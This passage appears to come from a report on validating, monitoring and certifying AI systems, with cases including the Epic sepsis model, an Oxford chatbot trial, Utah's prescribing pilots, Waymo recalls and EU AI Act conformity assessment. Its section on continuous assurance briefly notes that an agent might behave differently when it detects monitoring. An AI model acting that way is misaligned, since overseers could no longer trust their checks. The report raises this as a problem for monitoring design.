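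| Per 1,000 patients | 20% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 16 |
| Missed patients | 40 | 4 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 67% | 14% |

The last row is the positive predictive value, which equals 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)), where p is the share of patients with the condition. On the general wards, the nurses answer about six false alerts for every correct one, even though the developer's figures of 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity still hold. To make two in three alerts correct again without losing sensitivity, the developer would have to raise the specificity to about 99.2%.

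A buyer that knows how common the condition is among its own patients can do this calculation before installing the system. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting, but they often change too.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US company that sells software for electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

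In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of a sepsis prediction model, covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. The model had an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, figures that later reviews such as *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* still cite. At the alert level the team examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and identified 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Doctors had failed to give timely antibiotics in only 183 of those 843 cases, so most of the correct alerts concerned patients whom doctors were already treating.

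The burden on staff depends on how they use the alerts. If they assessed each flagged patient once per stay, they would see about eight patients for every true case. If they wanted to find patients who would develop sepsis within the next four hours, they would see 109 for every true case. *Transforming sepsis management* gives this second figure in its comparison of sepsis models.

Epic replied that the team had taken a hypothetical approach and ignored the tuning that hospitals need to do before they switch the model on. This is partly fair, since the best alert level does differ between hospitals. But the AUROC is calculated across all possible alert levels, so choosing a better one could not have raised the 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations, so the model did worse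 than chance in at least one of them.

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can retrain on its own past patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it first. To compare the sites, they set the alert level at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

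| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the original at every site. On the same patients, the original had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. Yet Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the original, compared with 95 using the new version.

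The differences between sites matter as much as the improvement. If Michigan had used Emory's alert level of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Prevalence doesn't fully explain these differences. MetroHealth's specificity was much higher than Michigan's, and its alerts were right more often even though sepsis was less than half as common there. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital, which made up a larger share of cases at Emory and MetroHealth.

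False alarms remain a problem, because a hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, or silence some of them, to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Epic also advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria in that hour, before the model could give a usable score, and the researchers excluded them. The accuracy figures therefore describe an easier set of patients than the hospital receives.

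The study has another weakness that a silent run would have avoided. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. A live alert may prompt those orders, and so cause a case to be counted as sepsis. The team did find that recorded sepsis rates hadn't changed after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring. It considered silent testing of both versions ideal but not feasible, because the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. The best time for a hospital to run a model silently is therefore before it starts using one. The study also did not measure whether fewer patients died, so hospitals know far more about how well the model predicts sepsis than about whether it helps patients.

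### People asking chatbots for medical advice

The sepsis model itself predicted poorly. In an Oxford-led randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine*, language models performed well alone, but problems arose when people used them. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) summarises the trial. The trial's lead author, Andrew Bean, also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

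Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is always breathless and exhausted. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each had a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) and heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, a German news report, give the main results.

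| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | About 43% |

People who used a chatbot were worse at identifying conditions than people without one, and no better at deciding what to do. The models named at least one correct condition in 65% to 73% of conversations, well below the 94.9% they achieved when tested alone, partly because participants left out details the models needed. Participants also often failed to adopt a correct suggestion because it was mixed with wrong ones. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, describes two people given the same scenario of a bleed around the brain. The one who stressed how suddenly the headache began was told to call an ambulance, while the other, who didn't mention it, got advice suited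 to a migraine.

Examination-style tests did little to predict this. The researchers compared user results with the models' scores on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The benchmark score was higher in 26 of 30 comparisons, and benchmark scores above 80% sometimes corresponded to user results below 20%.

Ute Schmid, a computer scientist at the University of Bamberg, told heise that the figure for the models alone is somewhat misleading, because people with expertise probably worded those queries. This is a good reason not to expect a chatbot to achieve 94.9% for a well-informed patient. The objection does not affect the comparison between the randomised groups, which is the stronger evidence. A more serious limit is that participants were acting out someone else's illness. People who are frightened or in pain may describe their symptoms better or worse than the volunteers did.

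All three models are now old, and companies have since released far stronger ones. A co-author of the study responds in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. The evidence for this is mixed. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models ten times each on 45 written cases. The best model was right 78% of the time, and accuracy did not improve overall from older to newer models. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, which advised patients in more than half of the emergencies to seek care within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

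Some of this measured failure may come from the tests. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were right 63.6% of the time under a constrained format and 70.1% under a more natural one. One structured prompt told the model to use only the information in the message and to answer in an exact layout, instructions that few patients would give.

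None of these studies tested the newer models with members of the public and a control group. Stronger models may have narrowed the gap by asking better questions, as doctors do when taking a patient's history, but higher scores on written cases are the same kind of evidence that misled people about GPT-4o. The Oxford result therefore holds for the models it tested, and the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

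### Rules in three sectors

Long before chatbots existed, regulators of medical devices, banks and weapons had to decide who should validate a product and how, and they gave the job to different parties.

A medical-device manufacturer states the intended use of its product, and regulators judge the evidence against that statement. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's 2017 guidance divides the evidence for software into three parts. The manufacturer shows that the software's output has a scientifically accepted link to the patient's condition, that the software calculates that output correctly, and that using it gives clinically meaningful results in the intended patients. The amount of new evidence needed varies. The US Food and Drug Administration clears most AI devices by comparing them with a product already on the market, often without a trial in patients. Even if a device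 does well in a good trial, its performance can differ considerably at another hospital, as the results from the four sepsis sites show.

US regulators expect banks to validate the models they use, including those they buy. The 2011 guidance that made this standard practice is no longer in force. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter dated 17 April, announced a replacement written with two other regulators. Under the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, validators still examine whether a model's design is sound and compare its outputs with what later happened. Someone with enough expertise, independence and standing to force a change should challenge the work. Banks should normally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need may use it sooner if it adds controls, such as limits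 on how staff use the model. If a vendor keeps its code or data secret, regulators still expect the bank to learn how the model works and check its results.

The new guidance is looser than this list suggests. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also places less weight on organisational separation, since a validation is now supposed to be judged by its rigour rather than by the validators' place in the company. That may spare small teams some pointless restructuring, but rigour is harder for examiners to check than an organisation chart.

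The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, the systems whose behaviour is hardest to predict. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, that the regulators planned to request information on banks' use of AI. The OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a separate framework for these systems. The framework suggests that controls, including independent validation, could increase with the consequences of failure, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

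Military buyers go furthest in testing with real users. US law defines operational testing as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, of whether typical military users can use a system effectively. A major weapons programme cannot move to full-rate production until it has completed such tests. The law largely bars the contractor's staff from taking part unless they would also operate the system in war. This prevents the manufacturer's best engineers from making a difficult product look easy to use. Many smaller software purchases fall outside the testing requirement, and the Pentagon has cut the staff of the office that oversees this testing.

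The EU AI Act is closest to the medical-device model. The provider declares the intended purpose of a high-risk system and then tests the system against that purpose. Under Article 9, this testing "may" include tests in real-world conditions, so a provider can meet the requirement without observing ordinary users. A hospital that wants real-world testing has to ask for it in the contract or do it itself.

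### When a model has no single intended use

All these rules depend on somebody being able to say what the product is for. A general-purpose model helps one person draft a contract and another decide whether a headache is dangerous, and evidence that it suits the first use is almost no evidence that it suits the second. Results also differ between groups of users. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) cites a trial with 50 physicians in which access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed strongly on its own. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4% without. The trials used different cases, so they can't show which kind of user benefits most,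 but they do show why the label "validated for medicine" would be too broad to be informative.

One answer is to validate applications and leave the model to other kinds of evaluation. A hospital, for example, can take the discharge assistant through every validation step, from local data to a trial. The OCC takes this approach when it makes "defined purpose and permitted use" the first component of its framework. A bank that permits an agent only to sort customer complaints can validate it for that use. If the bank later lets the agent pay refunds, it needs new evidence for the new use. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, a company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties.

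This kind of validation works when an organisation chooses the use. No organisation chose it for the people in the Oxford scenarios, who represent the millions typing their symptoms into a general chatbot at home. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), health has become one of the most common subjects people raise with chatbots. A use that common is foreseeable, even if the provider tells users in its terms of service not to rely on the answers, and only the provider can see how common it is.

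No provider could run a trial for every use, but it could rank uses by how often they occur and how much harm a bad answer could do, then test the highest-ranked few with ordinary people and a control group. Medical advice would rank near the top. The Oxford team needed about 1,300 volunteers, a small expense for a company that trains frontier models. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them for systemic risks, but not to test whether a person with chest pain makes a better decision after consulting a model.

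## Monitoring and re-testing after deployment

A hospital that has validated its discharge assistant knows how one version worked with one group of doctors over a few months. Those findings become less reliable as the system's inputs, users or behaviour change, which is known as drift.

### Why test results expire

The inputs may change after deployment. If the hospital opens a kidney unit, where doctors reduce many doses, the assistant has to summarise records unlike most of the 1,000 in the hospital's test. The right answer can also change while the inputs stay the same, for example when the hospital decides that every letter must explain why a doctor stopped a drug.

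Users adapt too. A doctor who has read 200 correct drafts will probably read the next one faster. More wrong doses could then reach family doctors even if the assistant makes no more mistakes than before.

The vendor may replace the product's language model with a newer one, which might write clearer letters but confuse milligrams with micrograms more often. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital may not notice the switch. The hospital can also change the system by adding tools, such as one that lets the assistant book follow-up appointments. A doctor can correct a wrong date in a draft, but if the assistant books appointments on its own, the same mistake can send a patient to the clinic on the wrong day.

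The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) gives two further reasons to repeat tests after release: evaluators do most pre-release testing in controlled settings, and a model may give different responses to the same input. The team reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants agreed that organisations should monitor their systems, but they described few settled methods. One said it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how".

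### From a log to a decision

Monitoring starts with a log. For each letter, the hospital could store the software version, the patient's record as the assistant read it, the draft, the signed letter, how long the doctor had the draft open, and any actions the assistant took with tools. These logs contain medical details, so the hospital has to restrict who reads them. Combining them can also be difficult, because the record software, the assistant and the appointment system may come from three vendors.

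The hospital then needs the ground truth, the correct answer for each case. Rao and colleagues note that this is often late, expensive or unavailable. The hospital may discover a wrong dose weeks later when the patient returns, or never if another hospital treats the patient.

Pharmacists can check a random sample of drafts each week, which gives an unbiased but slow estimate of the error rate. If they checked 100 drafts a week, they would expect to find less than one wrong dose a week even if the rate doubled from 0.4% to 0.8%. The hospital can also run the assistant every night on a fixed set of old records with known answers. This could quickly expose an unannounced vendor update, but it would not detect a change in the patients. For a faster signal from current patients, the hospital can track something it observes for every letter, such as whether the doctor changed the medication list.

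A simple drift alarm compares that signal with its normal level. Suppose doctors change the medication list in 10% of drafts during the first months, and the hospital sends 400 letters a week. If nothing changes, the weekly share will vary around 10% with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. The alarm computes z = (this week's share − 10%) / 1.5 points, and the hospital decides how large z must be before someone investigates.

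| Alarm when z exceeds | Share of drafts changed | False alarms if nothing has changed | Chance of an alarm each week if the true share rises to 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | More than 13% | About one a year | 69% |
| 3 | More than 14.5% | About one in 11 years | 35% |

With the higher cutoff, staff would investigate far fewer false alarms but would take nearly three weeks on average to notice the rise, by which time about 1,100 more letters would have gone out. The lower cutoff would halve that delay, but a hospital that used it to track 20 such signals would get more than 20 false alarms a year.

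An alarm shows that something has changed, but not why. The share might rise because new doctors edit more heavily, or fall because the drafts have improved or because doctors have stopped reading them. Pharmacists could distinguish the last two explanations by checking a sample of the drafts that doctors left unchanged.

The hospital should decide in advance how it will respond to each finding. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that organisations often lack a plan for responding to anomalies. After a drift alarm, for instance, pharmacists could check a few hundred extra drafts. When the hospital knows that a model version, record format or tool will change, it should re-test the assistant before staff use it, without waiting for an alarm. If re-testing puts the error rate above the threshold, the hospital should roll back to the previous version, or withdraw the product if no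 version passes. If a letter appears to have seriously harmed a patient, the hospital should suspend the assistant at once, even if it cannot yet calculate an error rate.

Rolling back may be impossible if the vendor has already retired the old model. A hospital can reduce this risk by requiring the vendor to give notice of updates and keep the previous version running for some months. It also needs doctors who can still write a discharge letter unaided.

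### Rules for changes and incidents

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Under Article 72, a provider must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life, and must use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. Organisations that use the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and report risks to the provider. The provider depends on this cooperation because it may not see for itself what happened to the people the system assessed.

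The Act also requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants could describe monthly retraining and its limits in the original assessment. Retraining within those limits would not be a substantial modification, but using the software to choose which employees to dismiss would be. Updates that keep the same purpose but may affect accuracy or robustness are harder to classify. The provider can only find out whether they do by testing again, so a provider that skips the test could sincerely believe that it needs no new assessment.

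The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews significant changes to a medical device before the manufacturer sells the changed version. Since 2022 it has had explicit legal power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the benefits and risks it expects.

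Suppose a manufacturer wants to retrain a hospital alert on data from more hospitals, and its plan requires every new version to reach a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Under the plan, it could release a version that scored 82% and 91% without another FDA review, but not one that scored 88% and 85%, even though the second version would miss fewer patients. Extending the alert to children would need a separate submission if the plan covered only adults.

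The manufacturer needs new test data for each version. The approach works best for changes the manufacturer controls, but a device that relies on another company's language model may change in ways the manufacturer did not plan.

Incident reporting covers failures that the tests and plans missed. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. In the US, medical device manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury. Some states have separate rules for developers of the largest AI models.

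Regulators can learn from an incident report how a system failed, but seldom how often it fails. Ten reports might represent ten failures in 1,000 uses or in 10 million. Rao and colleagues also found that incident databases use different criteria, that their coverage depends heavily on the news, and that companies have little incentive to report. A small harm spread over thousands of people may never appear as an incident.

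### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. Patients answer health questions and upload photographs of their faces, and the system recommends a treatment. It can prescribe only drugs applied to the skin, and Nolla's clinicians handle anything else.

Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, reviews prescriptions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the second stage covers the "next approximately 500" patients, which would extend it to about the 600th.

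If the physicians find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate, by the rule of three, is about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. With 600 patients it would be 0.5%. The 3% bound matters because physicians stop catching errors in advance after the first 100 patients. If the error rate were 3%, about 12 of the next 400 patients would get a wrong prescription before a physician looked at their case.

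These bounds assume that physicians notice every error. If they noticed only 80%, the bounds would rise to about 3.75% and 0.75%. A physician who sees the same photographs and answers as the AI may make the same mistake, for example if a patient has not mentioned a pregnancy.

The pilot could provide good evidence about common errors but very little about rare, severe ones. If one prescription in 5,000 causes severe harm, there is a 90% chance that the first 500 patients would include no such case. The pilot would need about 15,000 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one.

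The weekly sample would do little to fill this gap. If Nolla treated 1,000 patients a week and physicians checked 50 of them at random, a severe error would occur about every five weeks but appear in the sample only about once every two years. The restriction to topical drugs and the weekly check-ins with patients probably protect against such errors more than the sample does. Fadul also told KSL that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Finding no errors in that many cases would put the upper bound at about 0.03%, provided the cases resembled real patients, but KSL's report does not give the number of errors.

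The state receives monthly reports on patient numbers and any observed outcomes, so it can calculate rates as well as count complaints. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla responsible for monitoring and allows it to share data with state-vetted outside auditors. All parties must agree in writing to any amendment to the approved proposal. Fadul hopes to offer the service to patients aged 13 and over, and Nolla is also considering offering birth control. The acne results would be weak evidence of how the service would perform with a new age group or a new kind of drug.

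Utah has a separate pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and reviewers later sample about 10% at random. If physicians find no errors in the first 250, the upper bound on the error rate for that class is 1.2%. This bound is looser than one for all renewals together, but checking each class separately keeps a good overall average from hiding a fault in one class.

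The Doctronic pilot is more contentious. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter about it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, another law firm's account, reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. None of the incidents reported by then was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". This is somewhat reassuring about common failures, but severe failures could be too rare to have appeared yet.

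A draft state law published on 24 November would distinguish reviewing a prescription from monitoring the system. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a blog post on the draft, explains that a "meaningful review" would have to happen before the AI's output reaches the patient. Checking a sample would not count. Under that definition, only the first stage of Nolla's pilot includes a meaningful review. In the later stages, physicians would be monitoring an autonomous system, which the draft would allow only under a special agreement like the one Nolla already has.

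### Waymo's crash record and its recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has far more operating data than Nolla. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million of its driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported that November.

On 11 November, however, California barred the cars from freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state's motor vehicle department found that three cars had separately driven into closed construction zones. Another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".

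Waymo then issued two recalls, one for driving in closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped at police hand signals. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that vehicles entered closed lanes 11 times and that Waymo's filing contained no final fix.

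Waymo had already issued a recall in June after its cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Five months later, it had to issue another recall for closed lanes.

The recalls are compatible with the crash record because a fault can warrant a recall without noticeably changing the rate of injury crashes. Waymo said that the closed-lane problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries, so these events would not appear in a count of injury crashes. Even if they had caused injuries, the overall rate would have barely changed. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo had 180. If each of the 11 entries had caused one more injury crash, Waymo's total would have been 191, and its advantage would have fallen from 82% to 81%.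 Freeways also probably account for a small share of the miles, since Waymo did not open freeway rides to the public until November 2025.

Even 270 million miles are too few to estimate the death rate reliably. US roads average roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or about three over that distance. By the rule of three, a record with no deaths would put the upper bound at about 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely below the national average. A car that drives among road workers at freeway speed could kill several people at once.

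The injury comparison is more useful to a regulator deciding whether to allow driverless taxis in a city, because it covers a serious outcome over a very large number of ordinary trips. The closed-lane entries matter more when deciding where the cars may drive. California's decision was consistent with both, since it barred the cars from freeways but let them continue on city streets. Before lifting the ban, the state could ask Waymo to drive through several hundred varied closures on a test track, including some with missing signs or police directing traffic, and to repeat the test after each major software update. It could also require reports of every entry into a closed lane, since a rule covering only crashes would have missed these.

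### Continuous assurance for AI agents

Periodic checks could become obsolete faster for AI agents than for cars or prescribing software. An organisation may run many agents at once, and each may choose its own steps, use several tools and start other agents. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that auditors who review documents at intervals cannot keep up. They propose adopting a cybersecurity practice in which software continuously checks whether protections work and reports the organisation's current "posture".

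One method starts with a legal duty and turns it into a specific claim, such as "this agent cannot send customer data outside the company". The organisation links the claim to a risk, a control that reduces the risk, and evidence that the control works. For example, an automated check might try to send a dummy customer file to an outside address every hour. The method converts each result to a pass or fail and combines the results into a status for the claim, the system and the whole organisation. A failed check can therefore invalidate a claim within the hour, whereas an annual audit might not find the fault for months.

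Lupo and colleagues compared 13 existing frameworks and found that they lacked sufficient automation and continuous monitoring. Their own proposal reached the "posture-ready" level, but on a benchmark they had designed themselves. They also mapped Australian government guidelines to a deployment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. The mapping shows that an organisation can connect written duties to automated evidence, but not whether the method finds failures sooner than auditors would, or what it costs.

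Reducing every result to pass or fail also discards information that someone may need for a decision, such as how close the hospital's assistant came to its 1% limit. Running more checks produces more false alarms. If an organisation runs 1,000 independent checks a day and each has a 0.1% chance of failing by mistake, at least one will do so on 63% of days. Staff would need a way to tell these from real failures without switching off the checks that raise the most false alarms.

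Automated checks may also miss an agent that behaves differently when it detects monitoring, a difficulty Rao and colleagues list as an open problem. If another language model judges the agent's work, someone has to re-test that judge whenever its vendor updates it. A fair test of continuous assurance would introduce known faults, such as an excessive permission or a defective model update, into a group of working agents. Researchers could then compare how many faults the automated checks and a conventional audit found, how long each took, and how many false alarms staff had to investigate.

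## Certification: what a certificate says and which tests stand behind it

A hospital looking for a discharge assistant may see "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on a vendor's website. Before relying on the claim, the hospital should ask for the certificate and find five things: the object (what the assessor examined), the criteria, the assessor, the evidence and the period of validity.

The table compares a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, with one that a notified body issues under the EU AI Act. A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to check products against EU law. The validity periods in the last column come from the European Commission's *Article 44*.

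| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Notified-body certificate under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A company's way of managing its AI work, at named sites | A named AI system and its provider's quality management |
| Criteria | The standard's requirements and the controls the company has selected | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems |
| Assessor | A certification body that the company hires | A notified body that the provider usually chooses |
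| Evidence | Documents, interviews and a sample of records | The system's technical file, an audit and, if needed, further tests |
| Validity | Normally three years, with yearly visits | Up to four years, or five for AI in regulated products |

The object of a certificate, meaning what it covers, is the easiest part to misread. A vendor's certificate might cover its customer-service chatbots in one city but not the team that builds the discharge assistant in another.

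National accreditation bodies check whether certifiers are competent, using different standards for different kinds of work. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, explain that certifiers of management systems work under ISO/IEC 17021-1 and certifiers of products under ISO/IEC 17065. A certifier accredited only under ISO/IEC 17021-1 has not shown that it can assess a technical system. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, so they know these rules well but also have a professional interest in outside assessment.

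### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines

The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the company's documents, including its AI policy, its method for assessing risk, and a statement of which of the standard's 38 reference controls it applies and why it leaves out the others. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and follows samples of work through the records. For the discharge assistant, an auditor might pick one software release and ask for its risk assessment, the assessment of how it could affect patients, the test plan, the sign-off and any later complaints. The auditor also checks that the company audits itself and that its managers act on the results.

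One of the controls requires the company to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems, and the criteria for doing so. Suppose the vendor's plan accepts any version that states a wrong dose in fewer than 5% of drafts, and the latest version did so in 4%. The vendor has a plan, followed it and kept the record, so the auditor could find that it meets the control. The hospital, which wanted a rate below 1%, would reject the product. The standard sets no limit on the rate of wrong doses that the auditor could apply.

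Auditors can also miss gaps because they look at samples. If a vendor made 50 releases and failed to test 5 of them, an auditor who picked 5 releases at random would have a 58% chance of choosing only tested ones.

In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers. It adds to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 by specifying what an audit team must know about AI and how a certifier should decide how long an audit lasts. A team that understands machine learning is more likely to notice that a vendor tested on its own training data. The standard makes audits of the management system more competent, but it does not add a test of the product.

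To prevent this misunderstanding, ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars a certified company from putting the certification mark on a product or using it in any other way that suggests product conformity. A vendor can truthfully state that an accredited body has certified its management system, but printing the mark beside the discharge assistant's error rate would break the rules of its certificate.

### Who assesses a high-risk system in the EU

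The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment of each high-risk system, but the provider often carries it out alone. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets the procedure according to the system's use.

| High-risk system | Route | Does an outsider assess it before sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, including emotion recognition (Annex III, point 1) | Internal control or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body | Only if a notified body is involved |
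| Hiring, education, credit, policing and the other uses in Annex III, points 2 to 8 | Internal control | No |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts (Annex I, Section A) | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually, though some laws let manufacturers who apply harmonised standards avoid it |

Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, so an authority that disagrees has to show why.

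Internal control is a form of self-certification with three checks. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces them from Annex VI of the Act. The provider checks its quality management system against the Act, examines its technical file to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, the symbol manufacturers use to declare that a product meets EU rules.

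Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system, keeps that system under surveillance and examines the technical file. It can ask for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can also obtain access to the trained model when other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

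Both routes depend on the same file. Annex IV (European Union, 2024) requires the provider to describe in it the validation and testing procedures, the data used, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination. The provider must also include test logs and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. For a hiring tool, the file should therefore show who tested which version, on whose applications, and with what results for different groups.

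The Act therefore requires tests. Its weakness is that under internal control, nobody outside the company has to read the results before the tool starts ranking applicants. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products already on sale, can demand the file later, perhaps after a complaint. Signed reports help then because an investigator can hold someone responsible for a false one. The Commission can also move uses such as hiring to the notified-body route, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

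Jacobs and colleagues argue that an assessor needs to examine both the AI system and the organisation behind it. A single inspection is inconclusive if the system keeps learning or behaves in ways nobody can fully predict, so it matters how the company handles changes and surprises. The assessor has to come back to find out whether the company follows its procedures. Internal control has no equivalent of the repeated audits under Annex VII.

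Their mapping of the product laws also revealed gaps in the rules on which systems need an assessment. AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires an outside assessment. EU law exempts most custom-made medical devices from that requirement, even some in the highest risk class. AI used as a safety component in an exempt device is therefore not subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including those on testing.

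### New dates and missing standards

The EU postponed most of these duties in 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the start date of the rules for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and of those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, wrongly gives 29 May 2026 as the date the EU adopted this regulation. The Official Journal, which is the authoritative record, dates Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the text on 8 July, and it appeared in the Journal on 24 July.

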